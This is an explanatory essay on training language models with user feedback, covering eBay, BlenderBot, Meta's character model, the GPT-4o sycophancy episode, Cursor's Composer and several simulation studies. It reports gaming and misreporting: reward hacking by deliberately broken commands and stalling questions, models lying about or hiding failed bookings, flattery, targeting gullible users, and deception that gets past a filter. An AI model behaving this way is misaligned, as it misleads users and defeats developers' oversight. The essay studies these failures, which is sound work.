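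Logs show how often people rate, when they rate and what tends to accompany a thumbs-up. If they also include user identity, queue time and tool failures, a developer can test some explanations for the ratings, as Ziegler and colleagues did with the time of day. But logs don't contain the rating the same person would have given a different answer, or the opinion of someone who never clicked, so statistical corrections for selective rating have to rely on assumptions about both. Logs of thumbs ratings also don't include users' reasons for clicking. To find those, a developer has to ask users, or randomly vary one possible cause and see whether the ratings change.

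## What companies found when they trained on user signals

Several companies have trained models on these imperfect signals and published the results. eBay, among the first, translated product titles on its website from English into Spanish and let customers rate a translation from one to five stars when they moved the mouse over the title. In *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018) analysed 148,000 of these ratings. Three bilingual annotators rated 1,000 of the titles again, and their average ratings did not correlate with the customers' (−0.05). For instance, one title for bush beans got one star from customers and an average of 4.66 from the annotators.

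Kreutzer and colleagues suspected that customers were also reacting to the product, its photograph or the purchase as a whole, and that some rated maliciously. The annotators barely agreed with one another either (kappa = 0.12), so part of the problem may be that a string of keywords is hard for anyone to rate.

The star ratings did not make training more effective. The researchers measured translations with BLEU, which scores their overlap with a human translation from 0 to 100. The system started at 28.4. Using the stars directly as rewards left it at 28.2, and so did shuffling the stars at random among the translations. Training it to reproduce only the five-star translations raised the score to 34.4, but a random selection of the same size raised it to 34.2, and using every translation raised it to 34.5. The system improved because it was learning from product titles, which it had never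 trained on before.

A signal from searches worked better. When a customer searched in Spanish and clicked on a translated title, Kreutzer and colleagues rewarded the model for the words in the title that the customer had typed. This raised the share of search terms that appeared in the titles to 68 per cent, from 63 per cent when the model simply imitated the same translations, although BLEU scores hardly changed. A photograph or a low price may still have attracted the click, but the reward depended on the customer's search terms, which a late delivery would not affect.

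### Replies from users who were provoked

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, looked for signals in people's replies to BlenderBot, Meta's public chatbot. Using 3.1 million of BlenderBot's messages, they trained each classifier to predict one feature of the user's next message, such as its length or tone. BlenderBot then generated 20 candidate replies at each turn, and a classifier selected the one with the highest score. Crowdworkers compared the selected replies with the original chatbot's, and a language model labelled the replies for controversial and unfriendly content.

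| What the classifier predicted | Wins minus losses against the original | Controversial replies | Unfriendly replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| The user replies at all | −1.0 points | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The user writes at least 20 words | +12.0 points | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| The user replies with joy, in at least 5 words | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Each percentage comes from 200 replies, so the rise in unfriendly replies from 9 to 12.5 per cent amounts to seven replies and could be chance. The fall in controversial replies with the joy signal, from 34 to 17 per cent, is less likely to be chance. Pang and colleagues suggest that the chatbot got more replies from people by provoking them. If they are right, the provocation itself caused those replies, and training on a log perfectly cleaned of outside influences would still have taught the chatbot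 to provoke people.

### Why Meta kept thumbs out of reinforcement learning

Meta later worked on a much larger scale. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta wanted to increase engagement, which it measured as *breadth*, the average share of days on which a user engages with the characters, and *depth*, the amount of engagement among users who engage at all.

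The main reward came from a preference model trained on paid annotators' comparisons of two responses. Alongside it, Meta trained what it calls user signal models. Each one read the character's instructions, the conversation and the response, and predicted whether the user would take one specific action next: continue within ten minutes, add a heart, click thumbs-up, click thumbs-down or write feedback. The label was 1 if the user took that action and 0 otherwise, as in the classifier for hearts that Han and colleagues trained for Meta's general assistant.

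In a small study, the models for continuing and for thumbs-up largely agreed with the preference model about which versions were better. Meta used these two only for *rejection sampling*, not as rewards in reinforcement learning. In rejection sampling, a model writes several responses to a prompt, and the best one joins the training examples for the next version if it scores above a threshold. This method can only choose among responses that existing models already write, while reinforcement learning keeps moving the policy towards whatever scores highly, including text unlike anything in the log.

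Nie and colleagues attribute the decision to four biases, which they report as observations without figures. In one, which they call *delayed feedback*, users tend not to click thumbs-up on an early clarifying question but do click it on the concrete answer that follows. If a user asks for a birthday poem, the assistant asks for the friend's name, and the user then loves the poem, the log records 0 for the question and 1 for the poem. The thumbs-up model therefore came to favor wordy answers over clarifying questions. This is an example of selection into rating, described earlier, because a response's place in the conversation affects whether users click on it. The later answer is also a mediator. The question helped produce the good poem, but it doesn't get the credit it should when each response is labelled separately.

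*Ending bias*, by contrast, comes from a confounder. People often click thumbs-up as they leave, when the assistant is thanking them or wishing them good night. The end of the conversation causes both the pleasantries and the click, but a model given only the text attributes the click to the pleasantries.

Han and colleagues found that messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message in their data to receive a heart. They trained one version of the assistant with a moderate weight on predicted hearts and another with a large weight. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72 per cent to 2.0 per cent with the moderate weight and 2.8 per cent with the large one, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as before. The version with the large weight answered gibberish by repeatedly saying goodbye.

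That version also received 28 per cent more hearts in a randomised test with at least a million prompts for each version. Most of the gain must have come from something other than the goodbyes. Even if saying "bye" doubled the chance of a heart, raising the share of responses that say it from 0.72 to 2.8 per cent would add only about 2 per cent more hearts. Han and colleagues point to a more cheerful, bubbly tone as an explanation. The increase was greatest in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The assistant seems to have learned both a real preference and an accident of timing, and better statistics would remove only the accident. But the version's score from a separate model of helpfulness fell by 16 per cent.

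Nie and colleagues write that ending bias reproduces the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT. That is their interpretation, since OpenAI does not mention the ends of conversations in its account of the episode.

The third bias comes from what people use the characters for. The ratio of positive to negative labels differs greatly between, say, romantic role-play and image generation, so a model can predict ratings fairly well from the use alone, whatever the quality of the response. The use is a confounder, because it affects both what the assistant writes and how people rate it. If it shifts the predicted rating by an amount that depends only on the prompt, the shift cancels when training compares responses to the same prompt. But if the model has learned to reward romantic language itself, one response may beat another by being more flirtatious. Even a shift that depends only on the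 prompt matters when a developer applies one threshold to every prompt.

To find hard training prompts, Meta selected those with low average scores from its preference model. Long conversations received lower scores regardless of difficulty, so this method selected four times too many role-play and romantic prompts. Nie and colleagues switched to prompts whose responses varied most in score. An offset shared by every response to a prompt, such as the lower scores for long conversations, does not affect this variance.

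Finally, the signal models relied too heavily on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation. A user who is already delighted will probably click thumbs-up and will also draw warmer replies, so earlier mood is another confounder. It is also partly a mediator, because the assistant's earlier answers may have caused the delight. Comparing responses to the same conversation also removes the part of this effect that they share. A weaker but still serious problem remains. A classifier that gets most of its accuracy from the conversation may have learned little about which of two responses is better, and reinforcement learning depends on that difference.

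Earlier turns can also affect training by a route other than the reward. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from responses before the reward model scored them, but the average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They conclude that the policy copied and amplified the style of the conversations in its prompts. The reward model may instead have favoured cheerful wording that tends to come with emojis, which removing the emojis would not prevent.

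### Version 12

One version of Meta's model went wrong in a way the company could measure. Before each release, Meta calculated a *win rate*, the share of prompts on which the reward model scored the new version's response higher than the old one's. It calculated this separately for prompts from real users and from internal testers. Meta then ran a seven-day randomised test of each release. The table gives the results for the last six versions.

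| Version | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12 had the highest win rate on user prompts and was the only version to lose depth. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in depth runs from −5.6 to −0.2 per cent, so the fall is barely distinguishable from zero, but the contrast with the versions immediately before and after is clear. An influx of casual users is unlikely to explain the fall, because breadth hardly changed. Such an influx could lower depth, which is measured only among people who engaged.

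Nie and colleagues attribute the failure to overfitting of the reward model. They say training had pushed the policy towards responses that the reward model scored highly but unreliably. That reward came mainly from annotators, not from users' thumbs ratings. They do not say that the thumbs-up model caused the failure, but they cite the failure as a further reason not to use signal models in reinforcement learning.

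Afterwards Meta set a limit of 65 per cent on the win rate, with 60 per cent as the ideal, though the paper gives the limit as 70 per cent when discussing the signal models. Nie and colleagues write that versions 13 to 15 kept within the limits, but version 14 had a win rate of 68.1 per cent and one of the best results of any version. Version 11 was also above 65 per cent, and its depth rose by 18.2 per cent. The evidence for a particular cut-off is therefore weak. Version 12's two win rates differed by 27 points, while no other version in the table had a gap of more than 11. Meta now also treats a large gap as a warning, and on these figures it looks like a better warning than a high win rate.

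### The GPT-4o update that users liked

OpenAI's best-known failure with user feedback was an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The company released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. By Sunday 27 April, it had concluded that the model was behaving badly, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

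OpenAI published two explanations. In the shorter one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In the longer one, on 2 May, it wrote that the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT, along with changes to the use of memory and fresher data. In its "early assessment", each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they may have tipped the model into sycophancy. OpenAI believed that the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift.

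OpenAI did not publish a comparison of the same update with and without the thumbs reward, or any other experiment that could show that thumbs-up ratings turned the model into a flatterer, as people often say they did. It also did not say how much weight the new reward had. Some of the behaviour may have begun before the update. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times report, dates one of the first signs to March, when the company's leaders received emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. A reward added in April can't explain those emails, but they don't rule out user feedback in general as a cause, because OpenAI had already been using thumbs ratings in some form.

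The evidence about what users thought of the new model is better, though OpenAI gave no figures here either. Before release, the company ran an A/B test on a small number of users and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use, and the results were favourable. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test designed to detect sycophancy, and it decided to trust the users. According to the New York Times report, as quoted in Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone also objected, but the company overruled them after A/B testing showed that users kept coming back.

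The new model did better in a randomised test, so it must have been doing something that users reward, and confounding alone cannot explain what went wrong. Suppose the thumbs data had misled training only because an earlier version of the model used more bullet points and happened to run on days when the servers were fast. Training on the log would then have produced a model that used more bullet points. But in a randomised test both groups of users have the same servers on the same days, so the extra bullet points would not have made the new model do better than the old one.

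Users' expectations are also unlikely to explain the result, because OpenAI had thought the update too subtle to announce. The result doesn't prove that users in the test liked the flattery itself, though. The update also changed how the model used memory, and they may have liked that and tolerated the flattery. The training log may have been confounded too, and a test of the finished model couldn't show whether it was. But confounding alone would not have produced a model that users preferred, and correcting for it would not have stopped the release.

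OpenAI promised to weigh long-term satisfaction more heavily, to test for sycophancy before each release and to block a release over bad behaviour even if A/B tests looked good. The last two measures address the problem directly, because they use a judgement other than the user's. Weighing long-term satisfaction is less certain to help. Han and colleagues found that distant outcomes, such as whether a user is still active in the second week, are much harder to predict from a response than hearts are, because so much else affects them. People who gave more hearts on their first day were also more likely to stay. This is only a correlation, but it gives no reason to expect people to tire quickly of an assistant that pleases them. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) predicts several kinds of behaviour over several periods,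 so that a developer can see when one rises at the expense of another.

### Retraining on programmers' behaviour every five hours

Programming tools offer behaviour that seems harder to flatter. The company Cursor makes an editor for programmers, and its Tab feature suggests the next change to the code, which the programmer accepts by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward:

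- 0.75 if the programmer accepts the suggestion
- −0.25 if the programmer rejects it
- 0 if the model suggests nothing

If p is the chance of acceptance, a suggestion scores 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25 on average, so the model does best by staying silent whenever p is below 25 per cent. After training, it made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Assuming equally many opportunities, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The model did improve, because unwanted suggestions are distracting, but mostly by leaving out bad ones.

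GitHub originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, then found that this could favour a large number of short, simple suggestions. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company now also counts how many accepted characters stay in the code. An early attempt at reinforcement learning instead produced long suggestions full of unnecessary comments.

In March 2026, *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, described a more ambitious system that Cursor uses to train Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks by reading files, running commands and editing code. Cursor releases a version of the model, collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from its interactions with users, converts the users' responses into rewards and updates the model. It then runs automated tests to check that the new version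 is no worse before releasing it. The cycle takes about five hours.

Short cycles keep the data almost entirely on-policy. With on-policy data, outside influences on ratings cancel out on average if they are independent of the response, although Jackson and colleagues still describe the signal as noisy and say that it needs large batches. Short cycles can also make comparisons of raw ratings between versions misleading. A version that is live for five hours may be used mostly by European office workers, and the next mostly by Americans working late. These groups may differ in how readily they accept suggestions, as Copilot's users did.

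Cursor used A/B tests for its published results, which avoids this. It reports three changes for Composer 1.5:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The model's edit stays in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency | −10.3% |

Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or confidence intervals, so readers can't tell how precise these figures are. Even if they are exact, the improvement in latency makes the other two hard to interpret, because programmers who wait less may complain less about code of the same quality. Part of the 3.13 per cent could therefore be due to faster responses, and the published figures don't show how large a part. GitHub's results have the same ambiguity, since its 12 per cent rise in acceptance came with a 35 per cent fall in latency.

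Whether this matters depends on where the speed came from. If the new Composer writes less or uses fewer tools, the shorter wait is a mediator, and users are right to credit the model for it. If Cursor had instead improved its servers for one group in the test, the gain would not be evidence about the model. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), about the next model, treats speed as part of quality. That model's reward penalizes long work, and each additional step adds more to the penalty on easy tasks, where users feel a delay most.

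### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Cursor also described two examples of *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the developer wanted. Both involved cases that had no score.

Cursor at first discarded training examples in which its model, Composer, wrote an invalid command for one of its tools. Composer then learned to issue a broken command on purpose when it was likely to fail at a task. If success earns 1, failure earns −1 and the chance of failure is 80%, an honest attempt earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while a broken command earns 0 because the example is discarded. Discarding these examples created a selection bias that the model could exploit, because its own response determined whether the example counted. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping broken commands as negative examples.

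The fix is right when the model got the command wrong, but it would be wrong when the command was valid and the tool was down, as in the failed flight booking. If the log records both cases as "tool failed", training on it would penalize the model for an outage.

In the other, subtler hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because part of the reward depended on the edits it made and it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Cursor wants Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made it better to stop asking. The share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply if engineers hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward.

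Meta's thumbs-up model had the opposite fault of undervaluing clarifying questions. Neither system measured whether a question was useful, and the way each company treated a missing rating can explain the difference. At Meta, a question without a thumbs-up counted as 0, which was worse than the 1 that a concrete answer could earn. At Cursor, a question without an edit also earned no reward, but this was better than the penalty for a bad edit.

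The hack could also have inflated one of Cursor's measures, the share of edits that stay in the code. If a model avoids risky edits, a larger share of the edits it does make will stay, even though the model has not become a better programmer. Jackson and colleagues don't say whether the A/B test came before or after they changed the reward, or whether the share of responses with edits was the same in both groups.

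They are optimistic about such problems. They argue that a model that cheats in a simulated environment just gets a higher score, whereas real users with work to do will object, so each hack "essentially becomes a bug report". This argument holds for broken commands and endless questions, which obstruct people or change a metric that somebody is monitoring. It is much less convincing for behaviour that users enjoy or cannot see. GPT-4o's flattery first appeared as a good result in an A/B test, and models trained by researchers have learned to deceive simulated users to get better ratings. A faulty edit can also stay in the code because nobody has found the mistake yet.

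The signal will change as Composer takes on longer tasks. Most users now respond within an hour of an edit, but Jackson and colleagues expect them to return only every few hours and judge a finished piece of work. They think this feedback will be rarer but clearer, although it will not necessarily be clearer about why a task succeeded or failed. Over several hours, a colleague may change the same file or an outside service may fail, and a single verdict would cover hundreds of separate actions. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) proposes extracting written feedback on individual steps from users' messages during coding sessions and training on it. A message such as "you edited the wrong file" at least identifies the action the user objected to.

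## Simulations of repeated training on user feedback

A company that retrains an assistant on user feedback can see whether ratings rise, but often can't tell whether the answers got better. In a simulation, researchers write the rule that determines how good each response is for the user, so they can compare ratings with true quality after every round of training. They can start many runs from the same point and change one thing between them. They can also let a model learn to encourage drug use without any real person receiving the advice. However, simulated users behave as their designers decided, so a simulation can show that a mechanism works and under what conditions, but not how often it occurs in live products.

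### Recommenders that learn from their own suggestions

Researchers simulated this kind of loop in recommender systems before they simulated it in assistants. A recommender suggests films, songs or products, records what people choose, and trains on those choices. People tend to choose what the system shows them, so the record reflects both their tastes and the system's earlier suggestions. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulates a recommender that repeatedly trains on such a record.

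Their simulated communities had 100 users whose tastes never changed. Each item had a fixed true value for each user, and users knew in advance about 98 per cent of that value on average. Ten new items arrived in every round, and each user picked the item with the highest

(rank in the list)^(−0.8) × (value the user expects)

A user counts the tenth item on the list at only 16 per cent of its expected value, so they prefer it to the top item only if they expect to like it more than six times as much. An item's place in the list affects whether people choose it, much as a fast server raises the rating of any answer it delivers.

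Chaney and colleagues compared four common kinds of recommender with one that suggested items at random and an ideal one that had access to every user's true values. They averaged the results over ten runs. In one version of the simulation, they trained the recommender once, after 50 rounds of random suggestions, and then ran it for 50 more rounds. In the other, they trained it after ten rounds and again in each of the next 90.

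To measure how alike users became, the researchers paired each user with the one the system considered most similar. They divided the number of items both had chosen by the number at least one of them had chosen. Some overlap is desirable because people with similar tastes should choose similar things, so the researchers compared this overlap with the overlap under the ideal recommender. After a single round of training, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal and then returned to it. With repeated training, it rose above the ideal for every recommender except the random one and kept rising without a corresponding gain in value for users.

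The paper's title goes further than this result, since failing to gain value is not the same as losing it. Chaney and colleagues did find that the users who got the least value, relative to the ideal recommender, were generally those whose choices had converged most. Unusual tastes could explain both the low value and the convergence, because a system that represents people by a few features will serve people with unusual tastes badly.

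Testing a new recommender on an old log can hide the problem, because the test favours systems that resemble the one that produced the log. An assistant's log has the same limit, since it covers only responses earlier versions wrote. In a preliminary trial, Chaney and colleagues increased value and reduced convergence by weighting the logged choices, an idea related to propensity methods in recommender research. *T-RECS* (2021), a toolkit for simulating recommenders, includes a version of their experiment with both training schedules.

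### Learners that gain by changing their users

The users in that simulation kept the same tastes throughout. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied systems that can change the people they learn from. A recommender scored on predicting clicks can improve its score by making better predictions, but also by making its users easier to predict, either by shifting their interests or by driving away the unpredictable ones. The researchers call a change that an algorithm causes in its own future data *auto-induced distributional shift*. Such a change can be welcome, as when a collision alarm makes collisions rarer.

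An algorithm that learns only from the immediate result of each action should gain nothing from changing its users, because the benefit comes later. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a simple game in which a learner either cooperates or defects in each round. Cooperating loses the learner half a point in the current round and earns it one point in the next. A learner that counts only the current reward should therefore defect, even though always cooperating would earn half a point more per round.

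Learners trained with an ordinary policy gradient defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many learners now cooperated, although the reward had not changed. This replacement favoured learners that were doing well at the end of each interval, and these had often cooperated earlier.

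A company that trains its assistant on immediate ratings but keeps the versions that retain the most users also has a selection step of this kind. In that case, training on short-term ratings does not guarantee that the model won't change its users over the longer term.

Another algorithm, Q-learning, kept cooperating in three of five runs without any selection step. It estimates the value of an action from the rewards that follow it. Because it tended to repeat its actions, one round of cooperation usually followed another, and it attributed the point earned by cooperating in the previous round to the action in the current round. The earlier action was a confounder, as a user's earlier mood was for Meta's signal models.

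Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which showing readers a topic at the top of the page always increased their interest in it, and readers became more or less loyal depending on how much the top story interested them. Population-based training, which selects among learners, made the recommender accurate sooner, but readers' interests also moved faster and further. The mix of readers changed faster too, and typically ended up as a single type within a few hundred steps. Because these shifts were built into the simulation, the finding is only that selection among learners made them larger, and this held only for recommenders with more than 60 per cent accuracy.

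As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that when a learner invested in one copy, the next learner there got the benefit. This nearly eliminated the unwanted cooperation in most versions of the game, but it did not work in the news service.

### Training a chatbot to please simulated users

A language model can influence its users through anything it writes. To see what repeated training on feedback would do to a chatbot, Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had trained to behave safely, and repeated four steps:

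1. The model talks with simulated users.
2. Another language model takes the user's point of view and rates each reply from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. The rest have no rating.
4. The model trains on these labels with KTO, the method for single thumbs described earlier, and the updated model returns to step 1.

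The researchers ran this loop in four settings, with about 128,000 different opening situations in all.

| Setting | What tended to earn high ratings | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | Support for a habit such as gambling or theft | To encourage the habit |
| Booking assistance | No mention of a failed booking | To lie about the failure, leave it out or discourage the booking |
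| Action advice | The user's good experience after trying something harmful | To nudge users into trying it |
| Political questions | Agreement with the user's ideology | To agree with even extreme views |

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training continued. It also increased when Williams and colleagues repeated the experiments with Google's Gemma 2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

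In the action-advice setting, the outcome of a user's decision can affect their ratings. For instance, a user who is unsure about online bingo asks the chatbot whether to try it, and may then do so. In the simulation, the harmful action always led to a pleasant experience, which could raise the user's ratings for the rest of the conversation. The outcome was a mediator between the chatbot's advice and the ratings, because the advice affected the decision that led to it. The chatbot learned to leave out the risks, which made users much more likely to take the harmful action.

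### How blame for a failed tool becomes a reason to lie

Users in the booking setting wanted flights, hotel rooms, restaurant tables or event tickets. The booking tool returned an error every time, for example because a database was down, and users could not see it. The rater's instructions included the sentence "The user doesn't like errors." Under these conditions, an outside event can teach a model to deceive without any plan on the model's part:

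1. The tool fails, for a reason unrelated to anything the model wrote.
2. The model writes a reply. It usually admits the failure, but its wording varies at random, and a few replies leave the failure out or claim success.
3. The user knows about the failure only if the reply mentions it. An honest reply disappoints the user and gets a low rating, while a reply that hides the failure gets a higher one.
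4. Training treats each rating as a verdict on the reply, so it makes admissions less likely and concealment more likely.
5. More replies hide the failure in the next round, which gives training more examples of concealment to reinforce.

Suppose the model handles 1,600 failed bookings and hides the failure in 48 of them, or 3 per cent. The best-rated sixteenth, which is 100 conversations, become the thumbs-up examples that the model is trained to repeat. If every concealment gets a higher rating than every admission, 48 of these 100 examples are concealments, while all 100 thumbs-down examples are admissions.

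Adjusting for tool failures would not have prevented this, because the tool failed in every conversation and there was no confounding to remove. Users blamed the assistant for a failure it hadn't caused, but only when its reply told them about it.

If users blamed the airline instead, an honest reply would lose fewer points. But a false confirmation could still get a better rating, because a traveller who believes they have a ticket is happier than one who knows they don't. Showing users the tool's error message would remove the advantage of lying. A developer could also check each reply against the tool's record before counting a thumbs-up as a success.

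Williams and colleagues had some of the trained models write out their reasoning before replying. In the booking setting, one model wrote, "Mentioning the error is not helpful." In the therapy setting, the models almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. This written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at its reply, so it is weak evidence of an intention to deceive. But it suggests that a developer who reads a model's reasoning may find a respectable explanation for behaviour that the model learned because users rewarded it.

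### When only a few users reward harm

Most people who ask for help with an addiction would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging it, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population. "Gameable" users gave high ratings to replies that approved of their habit, while the others preferred replies that discouraged it. The model's input also included notes on each user's background, which described gameable users as gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot. Even when only 2 per cent of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their habits while behaving appropriately with everyone else.

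How the experiment selected ratings may help explain why so few users could have this effect. The experiment counted only the best-rated 6.25 per cent of conversations as thumbs-up. If it selected them from all users together, as in the published algorithm, the 2 per cent of users who were gameable could have supplied up to 32 per cent of those examples. Live products may similarly give small groups extra weight if people mostly rate the conversations they feel strongly about.

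The model could identify gameable users even when the notes did not describe them as gullible. In one variation, half the users were gameable, and the only clue was that they liked red while the others liked blue. The model learned to tell the groups apart even faster than before. In another, the two groups started with identical information, so the model could distinguish them only by their replies. It behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with gameable users and 20 per cent of conversations with the others.

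Averages over all users can easily miss such behaviour. When 2 per cent of users were gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

### Safeguards that made the deception subtler

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety training into every round. This did little to reduce harmful behaviour in the therapy setting, even when safety examples made up three quarters of the data. However, it improved the model's scores on the sycophancy and toxicity tests, so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the safeguard was working.

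The researchers had more success using a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to filter out harmful conversations before training. They tried several versions of the filter, including one with a long list of principles, one with a five-point scale of harm and one that turned the removed conversations into thumbs-down examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was best in every setting.

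In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter missed much of this behaviour, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the tool and that hiding an error was deceptive. Users disliked being told that a booking had failed, and the filter removed obvious lies, so the best-rated replies left in the training data neither admitted the failure nor obviously lied about it.

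In the therapy and political settings, the filter did remove most of the clearly harmful conversations, but the model still learned to produce harmful replies from the borderline cases that remained.

### How much depends on artificial raters

One objection is that the researchers built the result into the raters. They instructed the simulated users to dislike errors or to want approval for overspending, and then found that the model had learned to satisfy them. In the booking setting, they also told the assistant that users would not know about an error unless it mentioned one, and the simulated booking tool failed every time, which no real tool does.

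Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, but say they wanted to show that harmful behaviour can emerge in plausible situations, not to estimate how common it is. The experiment with 2 per cent gameable users suggests that unusual raters could matter even if rare. They also cite a study with human evaluators in which models learned from feedback training to mislead people about factual and coding questions. Repeatedly releasing a potentially manipulative model to real users would have been expensive and ethically difficult.

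The objection is weaker against the booking experiment than against the therapy one, because a traveller need not be gullible to dislike a failed booking or to be unable to see what a tool did. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o also shows that real users can prefer a more sycophantic model in an A/B test.

It is less clear whether the result for 2 per cent of users would carry over to a live product. The simulation computed a rating for every reply, but most real users never rate one. Ratings from a small group could also be lost among ratings that reflect slow servers or bad moods. And real travellers eventually find out that they have no ticket, and some would return to complain.

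### Asking for the rating after the consequences

If users rate a false confirmation highly only because they haven't discovered the truth, a developer could ask for the rating later. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this idea with chatbots that give advice on shopping, restaurants and online courses. They distinguish two quantities:

- *foresight value*, the average benefit over the outcomes that the user expects after the conversation
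- *hindsight value*, the average benefit over the outcomes that a separate model of the world predicts

An immediate rating reflects foresight value, which a chatbot can raise by making the user too optimistic. Hindsight value depends on what the user decides to do and what happens next, so the chatbot can still affect it by influencing the decision, as good advice should. But if the world model doesn't receive the conversation as input, the chatbot cannot raise hindsight value by exaggerating how well things will turn out. The world model may still make mistakes, but the chatbot isn't rewarded for trying to cause them.

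In the shopping task, a customer with a particular requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, chose among three products or bought nothing. Only the chatbot could see the full list of features. Liang and colleagues scored the customer's true benefit as follows:

- 0 for buying nothing
- −1 for buying a product that did not meet the requirement
- otherwise, the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid

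A customer who paid $500 when a suitable television was available for $400 would score 0.8.

A larger language model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customer, simulated the outcome of the purchase and chose which of two interactions had been better. When it judged the interactions immediately, training raised satisfaction but reduced the true benefit to below zero, and the chatbot learned to claim that products met requirements they didn't meet. When the simulated customer learned something about the outcome before judging, satisfaction and true benefit both rose.

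Liang and colleagues then tested both versions of a Llama-3-8B chatbot with 200 people. Participants decided whether to buy a product, then rated the chatbot. Buyers next learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers chose whether to return the product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
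| Immediate rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People gave the chatbots almost identical immediate ratings, even though one was leading them into bad purchases. This partly answers the objection about artificial raters, because the people in this test were real and did not notice the deception in time. However, the training feedback was still simulated. Participants also shopped for assigned requirements in only ten scenarios, with answers the chatbots had written in advance, and spent none of their own money.

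The effect seems to extend beyond shopping. Although the chatbot had trained only on shopping conversations, its average score on a set of tests for hallucination (invented facts) rose from 0.44 to 0.50 with hindsight training. The score was 0.43 with training on immediate feedback.

In a real shop, ratings given after the outcome would reflect more outside causes. The parcel may arrive late, the television may break, or the customer may see it cheaper elsewhere. At an airport, waiting for the outcome means that a false booking confirmation gets a bad rating, but a correct booking may also get one because fog has closed the runway. Fog unrelated to the assistant's replies only adds noise, which more ratings would average out, whereas they would not remove the bias of immediate ratings towards the false confirmation. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the additional causes are independent of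 the responses.

Ratings collected after customers receive their purchases may reflect more than the chatbot's response. If a chatbot often recommends a cheap shop with slow delivery, the delays will distort ratings meant to judge only its product descriptions. The people who answer a later request for a rating may also be a different group, since customers with a broken television have more reason to respond. Liang and colleagues avoided these problems by simulating the consequences, but they note that a simple simulation may not capture longer chains of events.

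### A small model that learned from its users every night

The simulations so far concern models that learn to please or mislead users. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) showed that feedback can also ruin a model because users are polite. The study followed small language models, with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters, that worked on tasks by day and trained each night on the attempts a judge had accepted. It included 127 runs, lasting from two weeks to a year.

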